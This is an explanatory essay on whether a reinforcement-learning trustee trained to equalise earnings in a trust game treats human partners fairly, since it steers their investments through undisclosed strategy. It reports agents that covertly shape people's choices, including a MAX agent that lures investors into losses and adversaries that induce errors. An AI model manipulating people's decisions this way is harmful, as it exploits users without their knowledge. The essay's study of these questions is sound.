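# Can an AI Be Fair If It Steers Its Partner's Contributions to Reach an Equal Split?

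## The experiment: a machine trained to equalise earnings with a human

Engineers can train an artificial agent to earn the same amount as a human partner in a shared task. The agent scores higher the smaller the difference in their earnings. It can reduce that difference by dividing what the partner contributes, or by acting so that the partner contributes more, until there is enough to divide equally. If an agent increases its partner's contributions in this way and both earn the same, people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about whether it treated its partner fairly, because they disagree about what fairness is.

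In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a machine to play an investment game with people and to equalise the two players' earnings. The machine did so partly by getting the people to invest more.

The three authors, who worked at Australia's national science agency CSIRO and at German and Australian research institutes, mainly wanted to show that a machine with a good model of how people choose can steer those choices; equality was secondary. In two of their three experiments, the machine steered people in ways that did them no good. In one, people chose repeatedly between two squares, and the machine timed the prizes so that people picked its target square on 70% of trials. In the other, people had to press a key for one shape and hold back for another, and the machine ordered the shapes so that people made 11.7 errors on average,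 against 9.5 with a random order. The authors call all three machines "adversaries", including the one that equalises earnings, but say the same method can serve cooperative ends.

Other researchers have since studied the harmful side of the subject, including Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues returned to the tasks with the squares and the shapes to find which parts of a person's decision process such a machine disturbs. The equalising machine comes from the third experiment, which used a trust game.

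### The trust game

In a trust game, an investor receives some money and decides how much of it to send to a trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee then decides how much, if any, to send back. The original version, from Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (1995), had anonymous strangers play once. Of the 32 investors, 30 sent something, and the average was $5.16 out of $10, according to EconPort's handbook entry *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*. On average, they got back slightly less than they had sent. If both players were purely selfish, the investor would send nothing, knowing that the trustee would keep everything. Across many such experiments, investors send about half of what they have and trustees return about 37% of the gains, according to *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*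 (2026).

When the same two players meet for several rounds, a trustee has a selfish reason to repay well, since the investor can respond in the next round. In the experiment reported in *Getting to Know You* (2005), one player's generosity strongly predicted how much trust the other showed afterwards. Hula, Montague and Dayan (2015), in *Monte Carlo Planning Method Estimates Planning Horizons during Interactive Social Exchange*, note that researchers have used the repeated game with hundreds of human pairs, and regard thinking ahead to a partner's future actions and beliefs as a normal requirement of dealing with other people. It is therefore ordinary for a human trustee to repay well in round one in the hope of a larger investment in round two.

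Dezfouli and colleagues used the ten-round form. In each round the investor, always a human, receives 20 units and may send any part of them. The trustee, always a machine, has no endowment of its own. It receives three times what the investor sends and returns 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of that amount. Because of the tripling, each unit sent adds two to the joint total, which is the two players' combined earnings. Over ten rounds the joint total is 200 if the investor never sends anything and 600 if they always send everything. Repayments move money between the players without changing that round's joint total.

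### How the researchers trained the trustee

The machine learned its behaviour through reinforcement learning. In this method, a program called the agent repeatedly takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Training gradually adjusts the agent so that it picks actions that lead to a larger total reward. Here, the designers chose how to score a game and left the machine to learn how to play it through training.

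This kind of training takes far more practice games than anyone could arrange with people, so the researchers first built a stand-in for the human players.

Dezfouli and colleagues first recruited 232 players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to play the investor against a trustee that repaid at random. (The article has "random investor" at this point, but the repayments are random in the online demonstration linked in their supplement.) Players generally invested more after a round in which they had got a larger share back, and the rest of the experiment relied on this pattern.

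Next the researchers fitted a tiny recurrent neural network, with only three memory cells, to the 232 players' choices. The network processes a game round by round, keeping a compressed memory of earlier rounds. From that memory it predicts how likely the investor is to choose each of five bands of investment: 0 to 4, 5 to 8, 9 to 12, 13 to 16, and 17 to 20. Fitting adjusted the network until it gave high probability to the choices the players had actually made.

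The researchers then froze this model of a human investor and trained the trustee against it. For each of the five possible repayments, the trustee's own network estimates how much reward the rest of the game will bring. It makes the estimate from four inputs:

- the human model's memory of the game so far
- the human model's predicted choice probabilities
- the investment that has just arrived
- the number of the round

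The researchers trained two trustees by this method and gave them different rewards. The MAX agent receives, in every round, a reward equal to what it has just earned: three times the investment, minus the repayment. The FAIR agent receives a reward of zero in each of the first nine rounds. In the last round its reward is

−|trustee's total earnings − investor's total earnings|

which is minus the earnings gap, the absolute difference between what the two players have earned over the whole game. The best possible score is therefore zero, and every unit of difference costs one point, whichever player is ahead. The formula contains no term for how much the players earn, for how the trustee treats the investor along the way, or for what the investor understands. It doesn't reward equality in any single round either. A FAIR agent can let the gap grow for nine rounds at no cost, provided that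 it closes by the end.

Finally, the two agents played new people from the same marketplace, 155 with the FAIR agent and 209 with the MAX agent. During each game, the model of the human investor used the person's moves to update its memory and passed the result to the trustee. The trustee's repayments therefore depended on an estimate of that investor's current state, given the game so far. The players received $0.40 for taking part and one cent for each unit they earned.

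The method assumes that people react to a calculating trustee roughly as the 232 players reacted to a random one. The researchers knew this might not hold and used a small network partly to limit the risk. Both agents did slightly worse with people than in simulation, and the researchers tentatively attributed this to differences between the groups of players.

### Who earned what

Both agents met their targets. The MAX agent earned more than either the FAIR agent or the random trustee, and the earnings gap was smaller with the FAIR agent than with either of the others. These differences were statistically significant (P < 0.001).

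Dezfouli and colleagues plot the totals but don't give the numbers. proto.life's *Artificial Intelligence Is Learning to Manipulate You* (2021), a magazine article for which Dezfouli gave an interview, gives approximate figures for the trustee's earnings and the joint total. In the table below, the investor's earnings are the joint total minus the trustee's earnings, and the average investment is calculated from the rule that each unit sent adds two to the joint total.

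| Trustee | Trustee's earnings | Investor's earnings | Joint total | Average investment per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAX agent | 270 | 145 | 415 | about 11 |
| FAIR agent | 230 | 240 | 470 | 13.5 |
| Random repayments | 190 | 260 | 450 | 12.5 |

An investor who never sent anything would finish with 200 units. People who met the MAX agent ended up well below that, at about 145, so on average trusting the machine cost them money. People who met the FAIR agent came out about 40 units ahead of the 200, and the machine earned nearly as much as they did. (The 10-unit difference between the two averages isn't the average earnings gap, which must be at least as large. A game that the human wins by 30 and a game that the machine wins by 30 would cancel out in the averages.)

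The last row compares the FAIR agent with a trustee that repaid at random, which was the best trustee for investors. Random repayments return half of the tripled money on average, or one and a half units for every unit sent, and a trustee that gives away so much falls behind. The FAIR agent earned about 40 units more than the random trustee, while its human partners earned about 20 units less than the random trustee's partners, even though the joint total was higher with the FAIR agent. This counts against the FAIR agent only if random generosity is a sensible standard, and it probably isn't, since nobody thinks that a partner owes it. But the result does show that the FAIR agent made everyone better off only in comparison with some alternatives.

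On these figures, people invested about one unit more per round with the FAIR agent than with the random trustee. This difference doesn't establish how much of the investment came from the agent's steering and how much would have come anyway in response to decent repayments. It would be more informative to compare the agent with a human trustee and with a machine that used a fixed rule to split each round as evenly as it could, without trying to influence the next, but the experiment included neither.

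### The arithmetic of an equal split

The strategies are easier to follow with the sums in hand. Let the investor send I units in some round, and let the trustee return a fraction f of the tripled amount. Then

- the investor earns 20 − I + 3If
- the trustee earns 3I − 3If

Setting the two equal and solving for f gives

f = 2/3 − 10/(3I)

and with this repayment each player earns 10 + I. The formula gives a negative fraction when I is below 5, and a trustee can't return less than nothing. So below 5 no repayment closes the gap. With an investment of 4, for instance, a trustee that keeps everything has 12 units while the investor still has 16.

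| Investment | Equalising repayment | Each player earns | Investor's result compared with keeping the 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 of 15 (0%) | 15 | −5 |
| 10 | 10 of 30 (33%) | 20 | 0 |
| 15 | 20 of 45 (44%) | 25 | +5 |
| 20 | 30 of 60 (50%) | 30 | +10 |

The last column shows that an equal split is possible when the human invests at least 5, but the human gains only by investing more than 10. Between 5 and 10, the human would have earned more by investing nothing, even though both players end up with the same amount.

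The FAIR agent's reward counts only the final totals, so the same calculation applies to the game as a whole. If the investor sends S units over the ten rounds, the totals are equal when the trustee returns 2S − 100 units, which leaves each player with 100 + S. This is possible only if S is at least 50, an average of 5 per round. The results fit well. Investments of about 135 units imply 235 for each player under perfect equality, and the actual averages were about 240 and 230.

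Comparing earnings over the whole game also helps because the trustee has only five permitted repayments. Within one round, these can equalise earnings exactly only for investments of 5, 8 and 20. For an investment of 10, the trustee would need to return a third, which isn't one of its options. Over three rounds with that investment, though, it can equalise earnings by returning 25% twice and 50% once.

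Suppose a cautious investor sends 4 units in every round, 40 in all. The best a gap-minimising trustee can do is keep everything, and it still finishes 40 units behind, with 120 against 160, for a score of −40. But suppose the trustee returns 75% in the first two rounds, and this encourages the investor to send 10 units in each of the remaining eight. If the trustee returns 25% in those rounds, it finishes with 186 units and the investor with 190, for a score of −4. Training therefore favours moves that raise investments, even without an explicit rule to encourage the investor, because the reward penalises the gap and small investments make the gap impossible to close.

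This incentive ends once the investor's total is certain to reach 50, because a larger total doesn't improve the gap reward. The reward is the same whether both players finish with 150 or with 300. The people who faced the random trustee already sent about 12.5 units per round on average, far above the minimum, so the incentive to raise investments should matter mostly with people who start by investing little. When the FAIR agent's partners invested more than equality required, the extra money was a by-product that added nothing to the agent's reward.

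The incentive also depends on how much money each player starts with. In the 1995 version of the game, both players began with $10, so an agent with the FAIR reward would score perfectly with an investor who never sent anything. After any investment, the trustee could restore equality by returning two thirds of what it received. In the ten-round game, the human starts each round 20 units ahead, and the machine can catch up only with money the human chooses to send.

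### How the two agents steered

Dezfouli and colleagues worked out the agents' strategies by looking at how much they repaid in each round for each level of investment.

The MAX agent starts with high repayments and then cuts them sharply. If the early investments are very low, around 4 units, it returns up to 75% of the tripled money. This loses the agent money in the short run but pays off when the investor sends more. In the last round, when there is no later investment to protect, it returns nothing.

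The FAIR agent opens in a similar way with people who invest little. When it receives less than 5 units in an early round, it makes a large repayment, which widens the earnings gap in that round. With an investment of 4, keeping everything leaves a gap of 4 units, while returning 75% leaves the investor with 25 and the trustee with 3, a gap of 22. The agent closes the gap in later rounds, when there is more to divide. Its repayments then become proportional to what the investor sends. At an investment of about 10, it returns around 30%, close to the third that would equalise earnings, and both players earn about 20.

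The FAIR agent repays the same investment differently as the game goes on. The researchers take this as a sign that it isn't balancing each round separately, since a trustee that did so would follow the same rule from the first round to the tenth. They think the agent adjusts its repayments "to guide the investors' actions to high values" so that it can then balance the earnings. The investments did rise over the rounds.

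Shaping means choosing one's moves for their effect on what the partner will do later. The paper uses the verb itself, describing opponents that "shape the choices of individuals" towards a pattern someone else has picked. Both agents shape, and in the opening rounds with a cautious investor a person would have had trouble telling them apart. The same large repayment set the investor up for a loss if it came from the MAX agent and for an equal share if it came from the FAIR agent, and the investor found out which only from the rounds that followed.

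### What the participants knew

It would help to know what the players believed about the trustee. Someone who sees a generous repayment as a stranger's kindness is in a different position from someone who knows that a program bases repayments on a forecast of the next investment. In *Biosensor Approach to Psychopathology Classification*, which used the same ten-round game with human pairs, both players knew all the rules. But those rules cover the endowment and the tripling, not a partner's strategy.

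Dezfouli and colleagues report that participants agreed to an online consent form and that CSIRO's ethics committee approved the study. They don't report what they told participants about the partner, such as whether it was a person or a machine or whether it had a goal, and their supplement doesn't reproduce the instructions. In its news release, CSIRO (2021) writes that participants "played games against a computer", and Donnellan (2021), in *AI can now learn to manipulate human behaviour*, uses almost the same words. These descriptions of the experiment don't establish what the players read on the screen before they started. It seems unlikely that anyone explained the FAIR agent's strategy to them, but this is an inference from the experiment's purpose, which was to test whether steering works.

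The researchers measured investments, repayments and earnings, but they didn't ask the players whether the trustee had been fair, whether they would play with it again, or whether they minded having been led to invest more. "FAIR" is the designers' label for a reward function. Donnellan also cautions that the situations were limited and unrealistic, and a game for a couple of dollars is a poor guide to how people would feel about a machine that steered their savings or working hours.

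The experiment therefore establishes that a machine can bring its own earnings and a person's close to equality, and that it does so partly by shaping what the person contributes. Whether that makes it fair is open to three answers:

- **The split settles it.** On the view of outcome fairness, which looks only at who ends up with how much and which economists have built into models of inequity aversion, the FAIR agent is fair to the extent that the two totals come out equal.
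- **The way the split was reached settles it.** On the view of procedural fairness, which asks for example whether people had a say and whether the other party treated them consistently and openly, an agent that works on its partner's choices by an undisclosed strategy falls short even if both finish with the same amount.
- **Steering is fair under conditions.** On this view shaping a partner's contributions is compatible with fairness if the agent does it in an acceptable way, for instance by announcing an equal-split rule in advance and then keeping to it.

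## The view that an equal split is enough

If fairness depends only on outcomes, the FAIR agent was fair if it and the human both finished with about 235 units, which anyone can check from the payment records. On this view, it does not matter that the agent made large early repayments based on forecasts of the human's next move.

There are good reasons to hold this view. The earnings gap is a number, so people who otherwise disagree will compute the same gap from the same game, without examining the machine's network. A designer also needs a number because reinforcement learning requires a score, and it is far from obvious how to score an agent's openness or respect.

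Requiring only an equal split also protects the weaker party without anyone having to find out what the stronger party intended. In the trust game, investors depend on the trustee once they have sent their money. A trustee who repays only to look good still protects the investor if both players end up with 235 units, while a well-meaning trustee who leaves the investor with 145 does not. This is especially convenient with machines, because the FAIR and MAX agents were trained by the same method with different rewards, and it isn't clear that either has any intentions to inspect.

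Finally, economic models in which people care only about who gets how much explain a surprising amount of behavior in experimental games. If people's sense of fairness depends mostly on outcomes, an agent that reliably produces equal outcomes gives them most of what they want from a fair partner.

### The Fehr–Schmidt model

*A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999) contains the best known of these models, which Fehr and Schmidt developed to explain why people look fair in some experiments and selfish in others. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of some money, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. Most proposers offer between 40% and 50%, and almost none offer less than 20%. Responders often reject low offers, though a selfish responder would accept any positive amount. But when several proposers compete for a single responder, who can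 take only the highest offer, the responder ends up with practically everything.

Fehr and Schmidt's explanation is that some people are selfish and others dislike inequality. For two players, they write the value that a person places on a result as

U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

where x is the person's own money and y is the other player's. The formula has three parts:

- **x** is the person's own payoff. More money is better, other things equal.
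- **α · max(y − x, 0)** is the loss from having less than the other player. It is zero for someone who is level or ahead, and grows by α for every unit they are behind.
- **β · max(x − y, 0)** is the loss from having more. It is zero for someone who is level or behind, and grows by β for every unit they are ahead.

Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0 and less than 1, and that α is at least as large as β. Giving the other player a dollar closes the gap by two dollars, so someone who is ahead and has β = 0.5 doesn't mind whether they give it or keep it. At β = 1 they would be willing to throw a dollar away just to reduce their lead, which Fehr and Schmidt find very implausible. They set no upper limit on α. A person with α = 4 who is behind would give up a dollar if this cost the other player $1.25, and some people do seem willing to do that. The assumption that being behind hurts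 more than being ahead comes from a 1989 study in which Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman asked people to rank different divisions of money.

The formula accounts for the rejected offers. A responder whose share s is below half gets s − α(1 − 2s) by accepting and zero by refusing, so they accept only if s is at least α/(1 + 2α). That minimum is a quarter when α = 0.5, a third when α = 1 and about 44% when α = 4. The formula also accounts for the lopsided market, because a proposer who refuses to outbid the others gets nothing and still can't keep the responder from getting a large share. Fehr and Schmidt prove that the responder gets everything in that game however much the players dislike inequality. The same preferences can therefore lead to even splits in one setting and extremely uneven ones in another.

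Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels published a similar model in 2000, in which a person cares about their own payoff and their share of the total. For any given payoff, they like an equal share best. With two players, the models differ because the Fehr–Schmidt penalty depends on the difference between payoffs rather than on shares. A person with 25 units whose partner has 35 has the same share, about 42%, as a person with 2.5 whose partner has 3.5, but the Fehr–Schmidt penalty is ten times as large in the first case. In bigger groups, Bolton and Ockenfels's players compare themselves with the average, while Fehr and Schmidt's compare themselves with each of the others.

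Neither model includes how a result came about. Fehr and Schmidt accept that intentions matter to people, but they left intentions out because the mathematics is much harder to use and the existing model, by Matthew Rabin, covered only certain two-player games. So their success with outcomes alone doesn't show that people judge fairness by outcomes alone.

### How well does the model fit?

Fehr and Schmidt also chose a set of values for α and β that was consistent with ultimatum games, and used it to predict behaviour in four other games. Avner Shaked, an economist at Bonn, attacked this step in a pamphlet, *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion* (2005). He pointed out that a proposer who offers half reveals only that their β is at least 0.5, yet Fehr and Schmidt gave all such people, 40% of the population, a β of 0.6.

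The choice of β matters in a market game where one proposer faces five competing responders. The proposer should get nearly everything if at least one responder is selfish and the proposer's own β is below 5/6. With β = 0.6, every proposer meets the second condition, and the model predicts this result in 83% of groups, close to the roughly 80% in the experiment. If Fehr and Schmidt had chosen 0.84, which fits the ultimatum data equally well, the prediction would have been 50%. Shaked also complains that they first described a test as "rather crude" but in a later survey called its results "quantitatively accurate predictions".

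The dispute resurfaced when Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, used the research on inequity aversion as a case study in how the field should tighten its standards. Fehr and Schmidt (2009) reply in *On Inequity Aversion* that they never claimed the ultimatum data identified a single set of values, and had offered only a first test. They admit to using a simpler set in three later papers, with 60% of people selfish and 40% at α = 2 and β = 0.6, because the mathematics with four types was too tedious. In one of those papers, on bonus contracts, the model predicted an average bonus of 6.2 where people paid 10.4, though its predictions for wages and effort were nearly exact. They also grant that the model is incomplete, since people also return kindness and punish hostility. Binmore and Shaked's alternative is that people bring various social norms into the laboratory. Fehr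 and Schmidt think this could explain any result after the fact, and that a simple theory that makes definite predictions is more useful.

Eckel and Gintis (2009), in *Blaming the Messenger*, defended Fehr and Schmidt by listing many games in which the assumption of pure self-interest fails, including the trust game. Binmore and Shaked answered in a rejoinder that neither reply had challenged any of their facts, and denied having withdrawn Shaked's earlier charges.

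Both sides seem to have a point. Fehr and Schmidt were careful about what they claimed in their 1999 paper, but if the values could have been quite different, the close match with the other games was weak evidence. Still, whether people care about something besides their own money doesn't depend on those values. Fehr and Charness (2025) reviewed the literature in *Social Preferences* and found that a large majority of people have some kind of social preference rather than being purely selfish.

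Estimating α and β is better than choosing them, and many researchers have since done so. Nunnari and Pozzi's *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (2022) pools 289 estimates from 40 articles. The weighted mean for α, the dislike of having less, is 0.467, with a 95% interval from 0.302 to 0.642. For β, the dislike of having more, it is 0.331, with an interval from 0.266 to 0.396. Tests showed some signs of publication bias, but both means stay well above zero after correction (0.340 and 0.400).

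Inequity aversion is real on average, but estimates of it vary widely. About 40% of the estimates of α are zero or negative, and the median is only 0.12. Where studies estimated both α and β, α was larger in only about 40% of cases, contrary to Fehr and Schmidt's assumption. Games with a responsive opponent give higher values of α and lower values of β than simple choices between divisions of money. We would expect this if some of the apparent dislike of being behind is really anger at the person who caused it.

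### The FAIR reward is not inequity aversion

We can use Nunnari and Pozzi's averages to check whether the FAIR agent is a machine version of Fehr and Schmidt's fair-minded person. The table below gives four possible results of the trust game, as average earnings per round. The two middle columns show the value that an average person would place on each result, as investor and as trustee. The last column shows the FAIR reward for each result, which is minus the gap in earnings.

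| Investor, trustee | Value to the investor | Value to the trustee | FAIR score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 35 | 20.3 | 31.7 | −10 |
| 20, 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 15, 15 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 20, 0 | 13.4 | −9.3 | −20 |

In the first row, the investor has 25 units and is 10 behind, so the value is 25 − 0.467 × 10, or about 20.3, slightly more than the 20 from an equal split at 20 each. The average investor dislikes the trustee's lead, but not enough to give up five units to remove it. The average trustee prefers the first row by a wide margin. The FAIR reward ranks the first row below the equal split at 20 each, and even below the one at 15 each, where both players are far worse off.

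The comparison with 20 each is close. An investor would prefer 20 each once α passes 0.5, which is well inside Nunnari and Pozzi's interval, so many investors would side with the FAIR reward in this case. The comparison with 15 each is much clearer. An investor would need an α above 1 to prefer 15 each, and only 10% of people are above 1 even in Fehr and Schmidt's original distribution, which has higher values than the later estimates.

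The last row, in which the investor keeps everything, helps the defender of equal splits. In purely financial terms the investor loses five units by moving from there to 15 each. But an average person feels some discomfort at having 20 while the other player has nothing, and so values the equal split more highly, at 15 against 13.4. (This assumes that they feel the same discomfort about a machine, which is doubtful.)

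The columns disagree because the FAIR reward is the Fehr–Schmidt formula with both penalties set to the same size and the first term, x, deleted. Without that term, no amount of money can make up for a gap. Fehr and Schmidt excluded people who would burn a dollar to shorten their lead by a dollar, and the FAIR reward would favour burning a hundred to do the same. The agent cannot burn money in the trust game, but its objective is still far outside the range that Fehr and Schmidt considered human.

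The FAIR agent is also more generous than an average person. With β at 0.331, a trustee who is ahead loses more from handing over a unit than they gain from the smaller gap, so in the last round they would return nothing, while the FAIR agent would return whatever closes the gap. Real trustees send money back, though, either because their β is above one half or because they want to repay a kindness.

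A defender could say that it is right to leave out the machine's own payoff, because a machine has no use for money and an own-payoff term would only push it towards the behaviour of the MAX agent. This is a good reason to leave out the machine's earnings. But the investor's earnings also count only in comparison with the machine's, even though the investor has a use for money.

### Levelling down

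An objective like this one allows levelling down, which means reaching equality by making the better-off worse off, or by leaving everyone poor. Defenders of outcome fairness usually reply that fairness is only one of the things that matter, and that a split of 15 each can be perfectly fair and still be a bad result. I think this reply succeeds in defending outcome fairness, but anyone who gives it has to abandon the idea that an equal split is enough for a designer to aim at.

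A later experiment illustrates how this can happen. In *Adversarial Testing in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated Dezfouli and colleagues' method but replaced the human investor with large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. They used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini-1.5 and DeepSeek-V3. Each model first played 200 ten-round games against a random trustee, with a prompt before every round that summarised the earlier ones. The researchers then followed the original steps to train a new FAIR agent and a new MAX agent for each model, and ran 50 games for each pairing.

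GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 were very cautious investors. They rarely sent the random trustee more than 10 of their 20 units, even after it had returned nearly everything. They steadily reduced their investments in the FAIR agent over the game, although it offered moderate repayments, and both sides earned little. Both sides had earned a lot when the investors were human, which Zhang and colleagues call a win-win.

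If an investor sends only 5 units a round, the best equal result is 150 each, compared with about 235 each at the level people invested. The FAIR reward is the same in both cases.

The investors' caution caused the low investments, so it would be unfair to blame the agent for them, but its reward gave it no reason to keep trying to raise them once it could equalize the totals. Nobody was poor in this experiment, because a language model has no use for the units it earns. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the results are weak evidence of how a current model would invest.

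GPT-3.5 kept investing fairly large amounts while the FAIR agent returned little or nothing in the early rounds, and the agent then repaid more towards the end to even things out. With people, the agent had opened with large repayments to those who invested little. Its reward was the same in both cases, and it learned whatever route to equality worked with its partner. If GPT-3.5 had stopped playing halfway through, it would have been far behind, so anyone who judges fairness by the split has to say when to measure it.

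### Equal by what measure?

A more basic choice is which amounts to compare. The FAIR reward compares final totals, although all the money in them comes from the investor's 20 units per round and the tripling of whatever they send. The investor also takes all the risk. After sending 10 units, they might get back anything from 0 to 30, while the trustee can't lose anything. Equal totals would leave the investor with 20 units, the same as if they had sent nothing.

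Many people think that those who contribute more should get more. Economists have studied several versions of this idea. Edward Elgar's collection *The Economics of Fairness* includes James Konow's work on accountability and a paper by Alexander Cappelen and colleagues on the different fairness ideals people hold. Fehr and Charness report in their review that merit, luck and equality of opportunity all affect which distributions people prefer.

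Suppose the investor sends all 20 units, which become 60. Three measures of fairness give three different answers:

| What the trustee aims for | Repayment | Investor ends with | Trustee ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal totals | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Equal gains over the starting position | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Everything to whoever put up the money | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The second measure seems the most serious rival to equal totals. It divides only the extra money, on the view that the two players produced it together, one by sending and the other by sending back. On this measure the FAIR agent did badly by its partners. Their investments created about 270 units of new money, but they gained only about 40 of those units and the machine got the other 230. With equal gains, the people would have ended with about 335 and the machine with 135.

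One reply is that the investor didn't earn the 20 units, because the experimenter handed them out. If fairness corrects for luck, the investor has no special claim to them, and it is reasonable to pool everything and divide it in half. Fehr and Schmidt use a similar argument for taking the equal split as their reference point, because participants enter the laboratory as equals, know nothing about one another, and get their roles by chance.

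That argument is much weaker in the running case. The human was always the investor and the machine always the trustee, so no lottery decided who would have the money. They also did not start as equals, since the human hoped to be paid and the machine was a program. Fehr and Schmidt say that the reference point people treat as fair depends on the social setting, and that identifying it is ultimately a matter for experiments.

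The measure also determines whether the agent has a reason to steer. An agent that equalised gains, like one that starts with as much money as the investor, could return two thirds of whatever it received and would have no reason to coax a cautious investor to send more. So part of the steering came from the designers' choice of what to equalise.

### Learning agents with unequal roles

Researchers who train groups of artificial agents have run into the same problem. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), Edward Hughes and colleagues gave learning agents a version of the Fehr–Schmidt formula. Social dilemmas are games in which each agent does best by taking what it can, but the group does worse if they all do.

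*Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that gives each agent its ordinary reward minus one penalty for being behind the others and another for being ahead. The method calculates these penalties by comparing the agents' running scores, in which recent rewards count for more than old ones. Unlike the FAIR reward, this reward still includes the agent's own earnings and applies the penalties throughout the game. An agent of this kind that made a big early repayment would immediately incur a penalty for the wider gap, and would have to weigh that against what it might gain later.

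Demir and colleagues tested agents in unequal positions. In Harvest, one of their games, ten agents collect apples, which grow back only if the agents leave enough on nearby trees. An agent can also zap another, which removes the target from the game for 25 steps. In one version, five agents got half a point for each apple and the other five got one and a half points.

With the inequity-averse reward, the low-paid agents fell behind whatever they did, collected heavy penalties, and stopped moving. The high-paid agents took the remaining apples. The researchers also tried rewarding each agent for keeping its earnings in line with the group's average. Under this method, the low-paid agents learned to level down by zapping the high-paid ones, which narrowed the gap, although nobody had programmed them to do this.

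Demir and colleagues argue that a raw comparison treats a difference in circumstances as a difference in conduct. In their example, one of two prisoners has a previous conviction and so serves five extra years whatever either does. If both cooperate, one serves one year and the other six, and comparing their sentences makes it look as if one has taken advantage of the other. The researchers instead place each agent within its own range, from the worst result to the best, and compare the positions. Both prisoners are then two thirds of the way up their ranges. The researchers also gave more weight to the fairness terms of agents with more influence over the game, and let agents rely on information from those nearby. With all three changes, both groups in Harvest cooperated, earned more and zapped less.

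In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) trained agents to value other agents' rewards as well as equality. These agents collected more total reward than inequity-averse agents and shared it more evenly.

Demir and colleagues' correction would not fix the FAIR agent, however. In any round of the trust game, the investor and the trustee can each earn anything from 0 to 60 units. Because these ranges are identical, putting both players at the same position in their ranges still means giving them equal totals. The two roles differ in who puts up the money and who can lose it, and a designer who thinks this matters has to add it to the reward separately.

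## The view that fairness depends on how the split was reached

People who think that fairness is procedural can accept that both players finished with about 235 units, and even that equal totals were the right goal. They object that the FAIR agent used a forecast of each investor's behaviour to choose repayments that would bring in more money, while the investor probably did not know this. This objection resembles that of a guilty person whom a court convicts by tossing a coin. The sentence may be the same one a careful trial would have led to, but the convict can still complain that nobody looked at the evidence.

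The case for this view is strongest if we change the method of steering but keep the split equal. Suppose a trustee takes over the investor's screen, sends all 20 units in every round and returns half of the 60. Both players finish with 300 units, more than the real participants earned. Because the earnings gap is zero, the FAIR reward would give this trustee a perfect score. Hardly anyone would say it had treated the investor fairly, so an equal split can't be enough for fairness. Someone could reply that the takeover was fair but wrong for another reason, such as violating the investor's freedom. Even then, as with levelling down, a designer who aims only at an equal split would be using an objective that rewards something nobody should build.

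The real agent's partners chose every investment themselves and could have kept all their money. The takeover shows only that some routes to an equal split are unfair. Deciding whether the FAIR agent's route was one of them requires a more detailed account of procedures.

### Rawls's three kinds of procedural justice

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls distinguished three ways in which a procedure can be related to a just result:

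- Perfect procedural justice requires a standard for the right result that is independent of the procedure, and a procedure that is certain to meet it. Rawls's example is dividing a cake equally by having the person who cuts it take the last piece.
- Imperfect procedural justice has an independent standard too, but no procedure that always meets it. A criminal trial should convict the guilty and only the guilty, and even a well-run trial sometimes fails.
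- Pure procedural justice has no independent standard. If people make a series of fair bets, whatever distribution of money they end up with is fair because of how it came about.

Rawls adds that pure procedural justice requires people to actually carry out the procedure. A distribution of winnings isn't fair just because fair bets could have led to it.

Someone who judges the FAIR agent by the split applies an independent standard, equal totals, and treats the agent as a way to meet it. The agent can't always do so, because no pattern of repayments can close the gap with an investor who sends less than 50 units over the game. The closest of Rawls's examples is therefore the trial, which can also reach the wrong result. But people don't judge trials only by how often the verdict is right. They also object when the police beat a confession out of someone who is guilty. The people who run a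 procedure can owe something to the person who goes through it, even when there is an independent standard for its results.

Without an agreed standard for the split, the trust game looks more like a series of bets. The investor may send anything, the trustee may return anything, and if those rules are fair, so is every result they lead to. The MAX agent's result, 270 units for the machine and 145 for the human, would then be fair too, which few people would accept. More plausibly, the rules aren't fair enough to justify every result, because the trustee alone decides what happens to each unit the investor sends.

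The cake is a better comparison for defending the agent. A selfish cutter cuts equally only because they predict which piece the other person will take, and nobody complains. So predicting a partner's choice and acting on the prediction isn't unfair in general. But with the cake, both people know the rule, and the person the cutter might cheat chooses after seeing the pieces. In the trust game, the investor instead commits money before the trustee decides, so the investor's only protection is how the designers trained the trustee, which the investor can't see.

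### What people count as a fair procedure

John Thibaut, a psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a law professor, began the experimental study of procedural fairness in *Procedural Justice* (1975). They compared two ways of settling a legal dispute. In one, each side's own lawyer collects and presents the evidence, and in the other, the court does so. Participants thought the first was fairer, whether or not the verdict went their way. Thibaut and Walker explained this by distinguishing control over what the decision-maker hears (process control) from control over the decision itself (decision control). People seemed willing to leave the decision to a judge if they could present their own case.

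An investor in the trust game has full decision control over the first half of each round and none over the second. They also have almost no process control, because they can't tell the trustee what repayment they consider fair or why they sent only 4 units. They can communicate only by changing the next investment.

Gerald Leventhal, a social psychologist, took a broader approach in *What Should Be Done with Equity Theory?* (1980). He proposed six rules by which people judge whether a procedure is fair:

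- Consistency: the procedure treats different people alike and stays the same over time.
- Bias suppression: the decision-maker has no personal stake and no fixed preconceptions.
- Accuracy: decisions rest on good information.
- Correctability: there is some way to change or reverse a bad decision.
- Representativeness: the procedure reflects the concerns and values of those it affects.
- Ethicality: the procedure fits ordinary moral standards, which exclude deception, bribery and spying, for example.

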